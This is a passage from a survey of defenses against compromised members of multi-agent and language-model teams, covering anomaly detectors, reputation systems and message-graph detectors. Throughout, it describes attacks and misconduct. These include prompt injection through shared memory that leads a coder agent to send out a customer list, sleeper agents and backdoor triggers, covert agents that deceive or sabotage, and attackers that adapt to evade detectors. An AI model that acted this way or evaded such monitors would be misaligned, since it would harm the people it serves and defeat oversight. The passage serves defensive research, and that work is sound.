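Often nobody can write down the rule that honest agents follow. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, for example, a team learns by trial and error to earn a shared reward, and each agent's behaviour is encoded in a neural network. *Decentralized Anomaly Detection in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kazari, Shereen and Dán, 2023) replaces the known rule with a learned prediction. After the team is trained, each agent trains another network to predict its teammates' actions from its own observations.

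At each step, the observer compares the predicted probability of the action its teammate took with that of the most likely action:

score = log(p(action taken) / p(most likely action)).

Suppose the observer expects a teammate to go left with probability 0.6, right with 0.3, and stay put with 0.1. Going left scores log(0.6/0.6) = 0, while staying put scores log(0.1/0.6), or about −1.8. An honest agent will occasionally do something unlikely, so the observer averages the scores over many steps and raises an alarm if the average falls too low.

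Kazari and colleagues tested this on StarCraft battles, a chase game and a food-gathering game, with one compromised agent in each team. They measured detection by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a detector rates a random attacked game as more suspicious than a random clean one. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. Against attacks not designed to evade the detector, the AUC ranged from 0.873 to 1. In a ten-agent StarCraft scenario with games of up to 150 steps, the teammates detected these attacks in fewer than 10 steps on average, with almost no false alarms.

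Kazari and colleagues then trained an attacker that knew about the detector and tried to do damage while looking normal. In most games, it had to do less damage to stay hidden. In the food-gathering game, however, it did as much damage as an attacker that didn't try to hide, and its teammates caught it only about 20% of the time. The researchers suggest that the agents' observations in that game may overlap too little for them to predict each other well, or that the task may need such precise cooperation that a small deviation ruins it.

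The original detector works with a list of possible actions, which doesn't suit a robot that can set a motor to any speed. *Distributed Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kazari, Shereen and Dán, 2025) extends the detector to such continuous actions by having it predict a bell curve over them. The score measures how far the action lies from the centre of the curve, relative to the curve's width. If an action consists of d numbers and the predictions are accurate, an honest agent's score averages −d/2 in every situation. The observer keeps running totals of deviations from this average in both directions, so an agent that is suspiciously predictable can also set off the alarm.

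The new detector's AUC was between 0.993 and 0.999 in four simulated environments against the attack trained to do the most damage. It was between 0.876 and 0.992 against attackers that knew about the detector. It stayed above 0.98 in the two environments where Kazari and colleagues tried two compromised agents at once.

The paper concludes that only attacks with very limited impact can escape detection, but its results are less reassuring. In one environment, a compromised agent that acted at random cut the team's reward from 37.6 to 30.4, about two-thirds of the drop caused by the most damaging attack, which cut it to 26.7. The detector's AUC against the random agent was only 0.677.

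A similar problem arises when vehicles share sensor data so that one car can detect, for example, a pedestrian hidden behind a truck. A malicious neighbour can send subtly altered data that makes the receiving car miss objects it would otherwise have detected. *MADE* (Zhao, Xiang and colleagues, 2023) lets the car test each neighbour separately by running its object detector with and without that neighbour's data.

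The car runs two tests on a neighbour's data. The first checks whether objects that the car sees on its own vanish or shift when it adds the neighbour's data. The second measures how well a neural network can reproduce the changes that the data causes. The network is trained on changes caused by honest neighbours, so it reproduces unfamiliar kinds of change badly. For each test, the car calculates how rare the result would be among honest neighbours. It rejects the neighbour if either result falls in the most extreme 2.5%, or if both fall in the most extreme 5%.

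The object-loss test ignores objects that appear only after the data is combined, because revealing such objects is the reason for sharing. It therefore can't detect an invented pedestrian behind the truck, and the other test would have to catch it. The attacks that Zhao and colleagues tried mainly targeted real objects.

On simulated traffic, MADE caught 95.8% of malicious agents at a medium attack strength and wrongly flagged 6.9% of honest ones. The attack reduced average precision, a score out of 100 for how well the car finds objects, from 61.8 to 36.4. MADE raised it to 58.5, compared with 59.8 for an ideal defender that knew which agents were malicious. Against the weakest attack, MADE caught only 59.3% of malicious agents, and average precision was 56.9.

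MADE can also lower precision when nobody is attacking. On data recorded on real roads, where the car's only partner was a roadside unit, precision fell from 65.0 to 60.6 with MADE switched on, presumably because the car sometimes rejected genuine data.

MADE doesn't need an honest majority because the car treats its own sensors as a trusted reference. In simulated scenes with four agents, Zhao and colleagues had three of them collude against the fourth. Precision was 14.4 without a defense and 44.0 with MADE, but it would have been 49.6 if the car had ignored the other three agents.

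### What carries over to teams of language models

A team of language models has no known update rule, so an observer can't calculate what the researcher's next summary ought to be. Learned predictions are also hard to transfer. Kazari and colleagues trained their 2025 predictors on 5,000 to 20,000 episodes of a fixed team doing a fixed task, whereas an office team may get a different request every hour. Detectors for language-model teams therefore use other evidence, such as the content of messages and the pattern of who sends them to whom.

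W-MSR has a more basic problem with text, because it has to rank values from low to high, and two paragraphs have no such order. One solution is to have agents score the answers and then filter the scores. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025) describes a system called DecentLLMs that does this. In earlier designs, a leader proposed an answer and the other agents voted on it. Several malicious leaders in a row could delay the decision, and the group might accept a poor answer because the agents never compared it with the alternatives.

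In DecentLLMs, one group of agents generates answers in parallel, and a separate group of evaluators scores them all. The system combines the scores using the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. For single numbers, this is the ordinary median. If five evaluators give an answer 8, 7, 8, 9 and 0, the median is 8, while the average is 6.4. One malicious evaluator can't ruin a good answer's score alone, but the method requires most evaluators to be honest.

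The evaluators also need to make different mistakes, which is a problem when they all run on the same model. Suppose five evaluators each misjudge an answer 10% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the majority will be wrong less than 1% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority will be wrong 10% of the time, no better than a single evaluator. Yang and colleagues warn that shared models, context or sources can make agreement look like stronger evidence than it is.

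If an attacker plants an instruction on a web page and it works on one copy of a model, it may well work on every copy that reads the page. The number of compromised agents could then jump from none to all at once, and bounds such as n ≥ 3f + 1 would offer no protection. Yang and colleagues point out that some teams create new agents while they run, so the share of malicious agents can change during a task.

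Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, used a simple game to test whether language models can reach agreement at all by talking to each other. Each honest agent starts with a random number between 0 and 50. In every round, the agents propose a number with a short justification, read each other's proposals and vote on whether to stop. The game ends when two-thirds vote to stop, or after 50 rounds. The group succeeds if all honest agents hold the same number and one of them started with it. No agent has a reason to prefer one number over another.

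Even without attackers, only 41.6% of 600 games succeeded. Qwen3-14B succeeded in 67.4% of its games and the smaller model, Qwen3-8B, in 15.8%. Across both models, the success rate fell from 46.6% in groups of four to 33.3% in groups of sixteen. Warning the agents that saboteurs might be present, when there were none, lowered Qwen3-14B's success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%.

Berdoz and colleagues then added between one and four malicious agents to eight honest ones running on Qwen3-14B. Even one made success much rarer. The malicious agents mostly kept the group from deciding before time ran out, and seldom got it to settle on an invalid result. They couldn't send different messages to different peers, so they were weaker than Lamport's traitors. With up to three of them, the group was also large enough to satisfy n ≥ 3f + 1. But that bound guarantees only that a suitable algorithm exists, and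 the honest agents weren't following one. They had instructions to see what most agents were proposing and to help the group converge.

The instructions may have caused some of the stalling. The prompt that warned of saboteurs told honest agents in one place that all agents had to propose the same number to win, and in another that only the honest agents had to. An agent that took the first version literally would keep waiting for the saboteurs to propose the same number. The experiment also used a single attack strategy and two small models from one family, with 25 games per setting, so it doesn't show how today's strongest models would perform.

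Earlier results on language-model teams are consistent with these, however. Berdoz and colleagues cite two studies from 2025. In one, by Grötschla and colleagues, coordination got worse as networks grew. In the other, by Wolf and colleagues, a single deceptive agent wiped out the benefit of combining several models.

A few lines of ordinary code would win this game every time without attackers by having each agent adopt the lowest starting number, and code could run one of the algorithms from 1982 if there were attackers. A team can therefore have conventional software exchange and count the votes, and use the models only to produce and judge the answers. This would prevent the stalling, but it wouldn't help if most of the models read the same planted instruction and voted for the same false price.

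## Can an agent's past conduct show whether to trust it?

Voting and filtering evaluate agents by their reports in the current round. A company that rents the same price agents every week can also check their past reports against its invoices, which show what each supplier charged. It can then give more weight to agents whose earlier reports were right and stop renting those that were often wrong.

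In this research, trust usually means what one agent expects of another based on its own dealings with it, while reputation means what other agents report about their dealings with it. In a large open system, an agent often meets agents it has not dealt with before and has to rely on witnesses, who may be mistaken or lying.

### Counting good and bad encounters

Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, gave a simple formula for turning a record into a score. If an agent has r good encounters and s bad ones behind it, the estimated probability that the next one will be good is

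(r + 1)/(r + s + 2).

A price agent with eight accurate reports and two false ones scores 9/12 = 0.75, because the formula adds one good encounter and one bad one to every record. A newcomer starts at 1/2 = 0.5, and a single good report raises its score to 2/3 rather than 1.

The same score can rest on very different amounts of evidence. Two good reports and no bad ones also give 3/4 = 0.75. The formula gives the average of a probability curve called the beta distribution. The curve is much wider for the shorter record, but a customer who sees only the score can't tell how wide it is.

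Customers can also give mixed feedback, such as 0.5 good and 0.5 bad for a job that was partly satisfactory, and feedback on a large order can count for more than feedback on a small one. To combine reports from several customers, the system adds up their values of r and s. It can also let old feedback fade. Suppose an agent behaves well 25 times and then badly 25 times. Its score is 0.5 if nothing fades, but about 0.14 if old feedback loses a tenth of its weight at each step. Fading also lets a cheat that reforms, or pretends to, recover its score sooner.

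Jøsang and Ismail calculated how scores respond to different sequences of feedback, but they didn't test the system against attackers. They also assumed that agents prove who they are and can't change their identities.

### Whose reports to believe

If the system simply adds up all reports, a liar's report counts as much as an honest witness's. Jøsang and Ismail therefore discount each report according to the witness's own record. Under their rule, a report of one good encounter counts as 0.625 of a good encounter if the witness's record shows five good encounters and no bad ones, and as zero if the witness has no record.

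Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, applied the same idea to whole file-sharing networks, where malicious members answered almost any search with fake files. Each member, or peer, scores every other peer by counting the good downloads it received from that peer and subtracting the bad ones, with negative scores set to zero. It then scales the scores so that the trust it gives out adds up to 1. Without this step, a malicious peer could give other malicious peers unlimited trust.

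Suppose peer A gives 0.8 of its trust to B and 0.2 to C. B gives half of its trust to D, and C gives all of its trust to D. A's estimate for D is then

0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6.

A can then ask its friends' friends, then their friends, and so on. After enough rounds, every peer arrives at the same list of scores, the principal eigenvector of the table of trust values. In a simulated network of 1,000 peers, the scores settled in fewer than ten rounds.

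This basic version is vulnerable to a ring of cheats who trust only one another. If every honest peer gives the ring just 5% of its trust, trust flows into the ring each round and never leaves, until the ring holds all of it. EigenTrust therefore gives a fixed share of all trust in each round to a few pre-trusted peers, such as the network's founders. If that share is 20%, the ring ends up with about 17% of the trust. To stop peers from inflating their own scores, EigenTrust has several other peers calculate each score and settles disagreements by majority vote.

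Kamvar and colleagues report that EigenTrust greatly reduced bad downloads in simulations, even when up to 70% of the peers formed a malicious collective. Byzantine agreement without signatures cannot tolerate that share of malicious participants. EigenTrust can because it starts with peers already known to be honest, but it protects less well if one of them joins the collective. Kamvar and colleagues left open how best to choose these peers.

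EigenTrust also assumes that peers who provide good files are likely to give honest reports. A malicious peer could exploit this by supplying genuine files and lying about its rivals. *TRAVOS* (Teacy, Patel and colleagues, 2006) addresses this by judging witnesses on their reports. An agent that uses TRAVOS asks witnesses only when it has too little experience of its own. It then checks how its own dealings turned out after similar reports from the same witness.

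Suppose a witness has rated several price agents at about 0.9, but only half of the jobs they then did for the company went well. If the company uses TRAVOS, it will treat the witness's next 0.9 as weak evidence and move it towards the 0.5 it would assume for a stranger. In simulations with lying witnesses, TRAVOS estimated agents' reliability more accurately than the beta reputation system did. But it can't help a company that has never tested a witness's advice, because it has no history to use.

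### How to cheat a reputation system

In a Sybil attack, one party creates as many fake witnesses as it likes. Suppose a price agent with two good reports and eight bad ones creates twenty fake customers, who each report one good encounter. The agent's score rises from 3/12 = 0.25 to 23/32, or about 0.72. John Douceur showed in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) that without a central authority to vouch for identities, such attacks are always possible, except under unrealistic assumptions about the resources of everyone involved.

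Discounting stops the simplest version of this attack because it gives no weight to witnesses without a record. The fake customers can get around this by first praising one another to build records. EigenTrust limits what such a ring can gain only while honest peers place little trust in its members. A more direct defense is to make identities hard to obtain or tie each one to a verified owner.

Real customers can lie too. If an agent has had eight good encounters and two bad ones, ten false complaints would cut its score from 0.75 to about 0.41. TRAVOS can learn to ignore a witness that habitually slanders or flatters, but not one that has always told the truth before lying once about something important.

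Agents can also behave well in their own dealings until the stakes are high. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had earned good ratings by praising each other and making honest sales. The buyer became suspicious just before the purchase, and the sale fell through.

One reply is to weight feedback by the value of the deal, for example by dividing the value of each past sale by the amount now at stake. A hundred honest ten-dollar sales would then count as less than 0.01 of a good encounter towards the painting, and the seller's score would stay at about 0.5. Another is to require evidence beyond reputation when the stakes are higher. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) describes this approach in ERC-8004, a standard for recording agents' identities and reputations on a blockchain. Customer ratings are enough for cheap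 tasks, while expensive ones need stronger evidence, such as having others repeat the work and risk a deposit on the result.

The easiest trick is for an agent to come back under a new name. The price agent with two good reports and eight bad ones scores 0.25, and it would need six good reports in a row to reach 0.5, the score a newcomer starts with. If it returns as a newcomer, two good reports raise its score to 0.75, the same as that of an honest agent with eight good reports and two bad ones.

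EigenTrust gives newcomers no trust at all, just like peers with whom everyone has had bad experiences. A cheat therefore gains nothing by taking a new name, but customers also avoid honest newcomers, who then have trouble building the record they need to attract customers.

In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001), Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick modeled players who meet at random, can change names freely and sometimes make mistakes. Cooperation can survive if established players treat newcomers badly for a while, since a cheat who changes names then has to go through that period again. Friedman and Resnick proved that no other stable arrangement does much better, so honest newcomers suffer because nobody can tell them from returning cheats.

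An entry fee would let others trust newcomers from the start, but it would keep out honest ones who expect to earn little. Friedman and Resnick also considered giving each party one free name that it cannot replace. Newcomers would then face neither a fee nor suspicion, but someone would have to make sure that nobody gets a second name.

### Trust scores in teams of language models

Language models respond to records of past conduct. In *CoopEval* (2026), six models played the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if both cooperate. Their average payoff was 1.10 with nothing to encourage cooperation. It rose to 1.77 when play was repeated, but only to 1.41 and 1.36 under two reputation systems. Direct experience raised payoffs more than reputation did, perhaps partly because repeated play lets a player retaliate. In *Knowing Whom to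 Trust is not Enough* (2026), language-model negotiators identified a covert adversary within a few games, but this alone did not bring them to agreement.

A trust score for a language-model team requires a way to judge whether a message is good or bad. He, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *To trust or not to trust*, used attention, the weights that determine how strongly a language model draws on each word it reads. In their system, A-Trust, a separate model reads every message between agents, and small classifiers check that model's attention patterns for six faults, including false facts, contradictions and irrelevance. He and colleagues trained the classifiers on more than 20,000 messages. If the result on factual accuracy is uncertain, a model with web search checks the message. The system blocks messages that fail any of the six tests.

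He et al. tested A-Trust on teams with three topologies, using physics, mathematics, programming and general reasoning questions. It caught between 77% and 90% of malicious messages, depending on the attack and the team, and flagged 7% to 10% of messages when there was no attack. Asking a language model to rate the messages directly caught at most 68%.

A-Trust also keeps a record for each agent and removes the agent if more than 80% of its messages over the last 20 queries were flagged. In the tests, this rule removed every malicious agent and no honest ones. Against an attack in which an intruder altered messages in transit, it cut the attack success rate from 74–95% to less than 3%, though it presumably removed the honest agent that sent them.

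The 80% rule suits agents that attack all the time. If an agent lies in half of its messages and A-Trust catches 85% of the lies, the system will flag fewer than half of the agent's messages, and the agent will stay in the team. The filter may still stop each lie, but the agent's record adds no protection.

*DynaTrust* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) defends against sleeper agents, which behave well until a trigger sets them off. A small model screens every instruction that one agent sends another and passes doubtful ones to a jury of agents with relevant expertise and high trust. Each juror's vote counts in proportion to its trust score and its stated confidence. The verdict then changes the sender's score, which follows the beta formula except that a bad action counts for much more than a good one. If the score falls below 0.3, DynaTrust cuts the agent off and starts a replica with the same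 role and an empty memory.

Li and colleagues tested DynaTrust on programming teams built with four different frameworks and five language models. It blocked 92.4% of attacks on average, compared with 48.7% for an earlier defense called AgentShield, and wrongly flagged 2.2% of harmless tasks. A stricter version that isolated agents after a single failure blocked 94.8%, but the teams completed only 66.5% of their harmless tasks, compared with 84.9% under DynaTrust. The trust history helped, but it contributed less than the screening and the jury. When Li and colleagues removed only the history, the system still blocked between 75% and 88% of attacks, though it wrongly flagged between 4% and 11% of harmless tasks.

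Even with heavy penalties, an agent with a long honest record can misbehave more before it loses trust. Suppose a bad action counts ten times as much as a good one. An agent with credit for 20 good actions falls below a trust score of 0.3 after five bad ones, since 20/(20 + 50) is about 0.29. An agent with credit for 100 good actions falls below 0.3 after 24 bad ones. In a 100-turn trial by Li and colleagues, a sleeper agent's score dropped sharply after attacks at turns 7 and 34 and partly recovered each time. DynaTrust didn't isolate it until turn 69. A sleeper can also qualify for the jury before its first attack, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that a coordinated group of malicious experts could protect one another.

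Ev-Trust is meant for markets in which agents buy services from strangers. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Ev-Trust*, measure how closely a reply matches the request and how far it departs from the provider's usual replies. A reply that breaks an explicit requirement, such as a format or a numerical limit, gets no credit for matching. A customer then updates its trust by Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability in the light of new evidence. Suppose its trust is 0.5, and a trustworthy provider would show such a good match with probability 0.8 and such consistency with probability 0.8, compared with 0.2 each for an untrustworthy one. The new value is

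(0.5 × 0.64)/(0.5 × 0.64 + 0.5 × 0.04) ≈ 0.94.

The customer combines this with reports from neighbours, which it weights by how much it trusts them.

Wang and colleagues simulated a market that began with 100 agents, all running on a small model, GPT-5 Nano. Over 100 rounds, the share of high-quality service rose from 79% to 98% with Ev-Trust and from 78% to 85% with EigenTrust. Malicious customers who gave good providers bad ratings took part in 3.1% of interactions under Ev-Trust, 30.4% under EigenTrust and 24.1% under the beta reputation system. But Ev-Trust did worse against providers who did low-cost, poor-quality work without outright fraud. They took part in 14.2% of interactions under Ev-Trust and 10.1% under EigenTrust. Wang and colleagues had adapted the older systems to their market, so the results may understate how well those systems can perform.

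Neither of Ev-Trust's signals would detect a price agent that reports 110 dollars instead of 90, because both answers fit the question and resemble the agent's earlier ones. An honest agent can lose trust when a customer gives it an unfamiliar kind of task and its replies change.

Wang and colleagues also worked out when honesty pays. An honest market is stable against a few cheats if

weight on future business × payment × advantage in being chosen > cost of honest work − expected penalty for fraud.

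Suppose a job pays 15 dollars, honest work costs 5, the expected penalty for fraud is 2, and the weight is 1. Trusted providers must then be more than 20 percentage points more likely to be chosen than distrusted ones. For an agent that plans to disappear or change its name after the next job, the weight is close to zero, so reputation gives it almost no reason to be honest.

### When the agent changes but its record stays

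A good record is useful only if the same agent does the next job. A language-model agent consists of a model, instructions, memory and tools, and its supplier can change any of them without changing the agent's name. Suppose the company's rented coder has completed 98 tasks without a problem and scores 99/100 = 0.99. If the supplier then switches to a cheaper model, the score stays at 0.99, and the first bad task lowers it only to 99/101, or 0.98.

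A customer who knows about the switch could immediately give the old record less weight, for example by counting the 98 tasks as eight, which gives 0.9. But suppliers would then lose trust with every update, even one that fixes a security flaw, so they might delay updates. Customers of a remote agent may also never learn that its model has changed.

When an agent is copied, the copies can share one record or each have their own. If a hundred identical copies share a record, it grows quickly and provides a lot of evidence about the faults they have in common. If each copy has its own, the supplier can retire those with bad records and rent out the rest, which has much the same effect as re-entry under a new name. The same difficulty arises when agents create other agents during a task. Yang and colleagues point out that a claim that a team can tolerate a certain share of malicious members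 is incomplete without a rule for how new agents inherit trust. If new agents inherit their creator's score, a compromised agent can produce trusted helpers. If they all start without a record, a team that creates agents for every task will consist largely of agents with no past conduct to judge.

Whether a DynaTrust replica deserves trust depends on why the original agent misbehaved. In the trial by Li and colleagues, the replica reached a score of about 0.95 within its first few turns. That is reasonable if the harmful instruction was in the old agent's memory, which the replica doesn't inherit. But if the supplier built the fault into the model, the replica would have it too, and the defense would have given a malicious agent a fresh start.

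An agent's record is least useful when the agent is taken over between two tasks. The coder has an honestly earned score of 0.99 on Monday, when it reads the planted instruction in the shared memory. It still has that score on Tuesday, when it hands over the customer list, and the score can fall only after someone notices the harm. A record is more useful against faults that persist from task to task, such as careless work or a tendency to send files to outside services when a tool is missing.

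A high score can even make a takeover worse. *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) measured how often agents revealed more information than they should across 1,488 chains of interaction, and found that the rate rose steadily with trust between the agents. An attacker who takes over the team's most trusted member can therefore expect the other agents to reveal more to that member. The company can reasonably use the coder's score to decide whether to rent it again, but should not use it to exempt the coder from the rule that a person must approve any file that leaves the customer folder.

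## How do detectors find a compromised member of a language-model team?

Since the coder's trust score gave no warning of the takeover, a detector has to work from what the agent is doing now. Most of the detectors below read messages between agents. Others question the agents, read the internal state of their models, or trace how a harmful instruction spread through the team. A defender's options depend largely on who runs the agents.

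### Messages and who sent them

*G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) treats a team's conversation as a graph. Each agent is a node, and each channel that carries messages from one agent to another is an edge. After each round, a text encoder turns what each agent has said into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The messages on each edge get an embedding too.

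A graph neural network then updates each agent's numbers using the messages it received and the senders' numbers. After a few updates, the network gives each agent a probability of being under attack. G-Safeguard deletes the outgoing edges of agents with high probabilities, so no agent receives their messages in the next round.

Tuesday's conversation in the company's team can illustrate this. The numbers in a real embedding have no plain meaning, so this example uses a single number, between 0 and 1, for how strongly a text calls for sending customer data outside the company. The planner's request for a price comparison gets 0. The researcher's summary, which is mostly about prices but repeats the planted instruction, gets 0.4. The coder's message to the mailer, with the customer list and the outside address, gets 0.8. The mailer's short reply gets 0.1.

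The edges run from the planner to the researcher and the coder, from the researcher to the coder, and from the coder to the mailer. The researcher reaches the coder through the shared memory, so the company has to log a message each time the coder reads a note there. Otherwise the graph will be missing this edge.

Suppose the network has learned to subtract the average of what an agent received from what it produced:

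planner: 0, since it received nothing from the others

researcher: 0.4 − 0 = 0.4

coder: 0.8 − (0 + 0.4)/2 = 0.6

mailer: 0.1 − 0.8 = −0.7

The final step turns these differences into probabilities, for instance 0.73 for the coder, 0.27 for the researcher and almost zero for the other two. If the threshold is 0.5, G-Safeguard flags only the coder. The mailer handled the most suspicious message, but the graph shows that the message came from another agent.

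G-Safeguard now cuts the edge from the coder to the mailer, but this may be too late. It checks the team at the end of a round, and within a round each agent acts after the agents that send it messages. If the mailer can send email as soon as it gets a request, the customer list has already left the company. The planted instruction also stays in the shared memory, and the researcher that put it there keeps its edges. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some agents are already compromised by the time G-Safeguard identifies an attacker.

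The method is better suited to teams that debate a question for several rounds before acting on the answer, and most of the tests used such teams. Some members argued for wrong answers, passed on instructions hidden in tool output, or worked from falsified memories. The attack success rate in these tests is the share of agents that behave maliciously or give a wrong answer, so it includes honest mistakes.

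In a chain of GPT-4o-mini agents, with attackers arguing for wrong answers to common-sense questions, this rate started at 29.1%. After three rounds it was 45.9% without a defense and 27.5% with G-Safeguard. In a star of DeepSeek-V3 agents, where all messages pass through one central agent, the rate rose from 24.7% to 74.4% without a defense and to 29.1% with G-Safeguard. G-Safeguard kept the attack from spreading, so the rate stayed close to its starting level.

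Wang and colleagues trained the network only on conversations between GPT-4o-mini agents, but it also worked for most other models. The clearest exception was Claude 3.5 Haiku. Tool attacks on teams using this model succeeded more often with G-Safeguard than without it in all four topologies. In a chain, for example, the success rate was 29.2% with G-Safeguard and 20.8% without it. The network also worked on larger teams. After training on teams of eight, it cut the attack success rate in a team of 65 from 50.8% to 11.5%.

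### Training without examples of attacks

G-Safeguard learns from conversations with labelled attackers. Companies rarely have such labels for their own agents, and new attacks may not resemble old ones. *BlindGuard* (Miao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore trains a detector on conversations without attacks.

BlindGuard describes each agent by three embeddings: its own reply, the average reply of its neighbours, and the average reply of the whole team. To learn what an anomaly might look like, it creates artificial ones by pushing the embeddings of some honest replies in a random direction:

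fake = real + 0.8 × (length of real) × (random direction).

An embedding of length 10, for example, moves by 8. BlindGuard then trains a small network to place honest agents close together and the altered ones far from them. When deployed, it rates agents as more suspicious the less they resemble the team on average.

This works only if the attackers are a minority. Suppose three of eight agents are attackers, and similarity is 0.9 within each group and 0.3 between the groups. If each agent's average includes its similarity of 1 to itself, an honest agent's average similarity is 0.69 and an attacker's is 0.54, so the attackers stand out. With five attackers, the two figures swap, and BlindGuard would flag the honest agents.

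Miao and colleagues compared the two detectors on teams of GPT-4o-mini agents, using the AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Across six attack settings and four topologies, BlindGuard's AUC ranged from 0.60 to 0.94, while G-Safeguard's was at least 0.94. But they had trained G-Safeguard on labelled examples of the same kind of attack. When they trained both detectors in the prompt-injection setting and tested them on falsified memories, G-Safeguard's AUC fell to 0.60–0.64, while BlindGuard's was 0.73–0.79. A company would do better with G-Safeguard if it knows which attack to expect, and with BlindGuard otherwise.

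Some of BlindGuard's performance comes from the text encoder. Miao and colleagues ranked agents by comparing their raw embeddings, without a trained detector. Against falsified memories, this gave an AUC between 0.71 and 0.75, compared with 0.73 to 0.76 for BlindGuard. Against prompt injection, training helped more in three of the four topologies and slightly reduced performance in the fourth.

When attackers adapted to the detector by imitating the reasoning behind a correct answer, BlindGuard's AUC stayed between 0.76 and 0.84, about the same as before. A weaker underlying model was a bigger problem. When the agents ran on Qwen3-8B in a random topology, prompt injection reached 75.3% of agents without a defense, 46.0% with BlindGuard and 21.0% with G-Safeguard.

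*Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) addresses a different weakness, which is that a single embedding for a whole reply can hide a short harmful passage, such as one planted sentence in a long summary of supplier prices. Its detector, XG-Guard, computes an embedding for each token (a word or part of a word) as well as for the whole reply. It averages the embeddings of all agents to get the theme of the conversation, then measures how far each agent's reply and each of its tokens lie from that theme. It needs only attack-free conversations for training, in which it learns to match agents with the theme of their own conversation rather than with the themes of other conversations.

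A few unusual tokens can pull the theme towards the attacker, so XG-Guard weights the token score by how closely it has moved with the reply score, and reverses it if the two move in opposite directions. When Pan and colleagues averaged the two scores instead, the AUC for tool attacks in tree-shaped teams fell from 0.996 to 0.483, slightly worse than guessing. The reply score alone gave an AUC of 0.907.

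XG-Guard beat BlindGuard in all 24 combinations of attack and topology. Pan and colleagues write that XG-Guard's AUC exceeded 0.90 in every setting, but their results include 0.871 and 0.898. Better detection did not always protect the team much better. Against prompt injection on common-sense questions in a random topology, XG-Guard's AUC was 0.907 and BlindGuard's was 0.751, but the attack success rate after three rounds was 25.0% with either, compared with 38.0% without a defense.

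XG-Guard can also show which tokens made an agent look suspicious, and this would help a person decide whether an alarm is justified. In one example it highlighted a phrase about finding someone's personal details. It sometimes highlighted punctuation too, because the encoder mixes information from nearby words into it.

BlindGuard and XG-Guard both flag the three agents with the highest scores, which assumes that three agents are compromised. That was true in all of Miao and colleagues' main tests. In a team with three attackers, the detectors cut off one honest agent for every attacker they miss. In the company's team of four, where only the coder is compromised, they would cut off at least two honest agents.

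Miao and colleagues tried a fixed threshold instead, which doesn't require knowing the number of attackers. It worked about as well in a chain. In a star with falsified memories, however, the attack success rate was 15.7% with the fixed threshold, compared with 9.3% when the number of attackers was known and 27.0% without a defense.

Detectors that flag agents for differing from the rest face another difficulty in an office team. In a debate, all agents answer the same question, so honest replies tend to resemble each other. In an office team, the coder writes scripts while the researcher writes summaries, so an honest coder could look unusual every day. The detector would have to learn what is normal for each role.

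### Questions and peer review

The detectors described so far rely on an agent revealing itself during its normal work. *Who's the Mole?* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that try to stay hidden. These malicious agents remain polite, fluent and in role while they argue for a defensible but inferior solution, shift the discussion to a different problem, present false information as common knowledge, or waste time on needless checks. An agent that runs needless checks may never make a wrong statement, but it raises the bill if the customer pays by the amount of text.

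The detector AgentXposed asks an agent increasingly pointed questions about itself and the task, while monitoring how it behaves towards the other agents. It uses HEXACO, a model of human personality with six traits, one of which combines honesty and humility. It also draws on the Reid technique, which police interrogators use to draw out hidden intentions. The defender sees only the task and the conversation, and doesn't need access to the agents' instructions or models.

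If AgentXposed classifies an agent as malicious, it can remove the agent or send it a message that steers it back to its assigned role. Xie and colleagues tested the system on six sets of questions and tasks, using teams with a central coordinator, teams of equals, and teams with several levels. They report high accuracy against their four covert behaviours and two more familiar attacks, and better detection with HEXACO than with two other personality models, the Big Five and Myers-Briggs.

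A later comparison was less favourable. Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PropGuard*, tested AgentXposed against prompt injection, tool attacks and falsified memories. In teams arranged as chains or trees, it usually changed the attack success rate by only a few percentage points, but on mathematics problems it raised the rate from 24.7% to 37.7% in a chain and from 23.3% to 43.0% in a tree. AgentXposed was mainly built to detect covert attacks, and Yan and colleagues were testing it on other kinds, as a rival to their own system. Still, the results suggest that its success depends heavily on the kind of attack.

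Questioning may also fail to expose the coder in the running example, because it has no hidden intention to reveal. It read a note about "price verification" in the shared memory and took it for a legitimate instruction, so it could answer every question about its honesty and goals truthfully and still send the list. Questioning seems more promising for detecting a malicious agent that has been told to deceive the others, though such an agent can also be told how to answer.

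*PeerGuard* (Fan and Li, 2025) has agents inspect each other's reasoning to detect backdoors, which are hidden rules that make an agent behave normally until a certain trigger appears. In the tests, the attacker instructed agents to choose option C whenever a question contained a particular meaningless string. The agents did so on more than 90% of the questions containing that string.

PeerGuard gives every agent a template that makes it write out its reasoning step by step before answering. In the next round, each agent checks whether another agent's answer follows from its reasoning. This exposes the backdoor because the backdoor dictates the agent's answer but not its reasoning. In one of Fan and Li's examples, an agent explained that gravity keeps the planets in orbit, then chose the option "electricity."

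Fan and Li tested PeerGuard on pairs of agents running GPT-4o or Llama 3 that answered multiple-choice questions. It caught between 77% and 97% of the answers that the trigger had changed, and flagged between 0.5% and 8.4% of answers to questions without the trigger. When they replaced the template with a plain request to think step by step, detection fell to between 39% and 77%. PeerGuard worked even when both agents had the backdoor, because the backdoor didn't stop them from noticing each other's contradictions.

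In larger teams, every agent would check every other agent's reasoning, but Fan and Li tested only pairs. More importantly, the check finds contradictions but not false premises. If the coder explains that the notes call for price verification and that this requires the customer list, its action follows from its reasoning, and a reviewer would catch the problem only by asking where the notes came from. An attacker who controls the coder's instructions could also tell it to write reasoning that supports the wrong answer.

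### The model's hidden states

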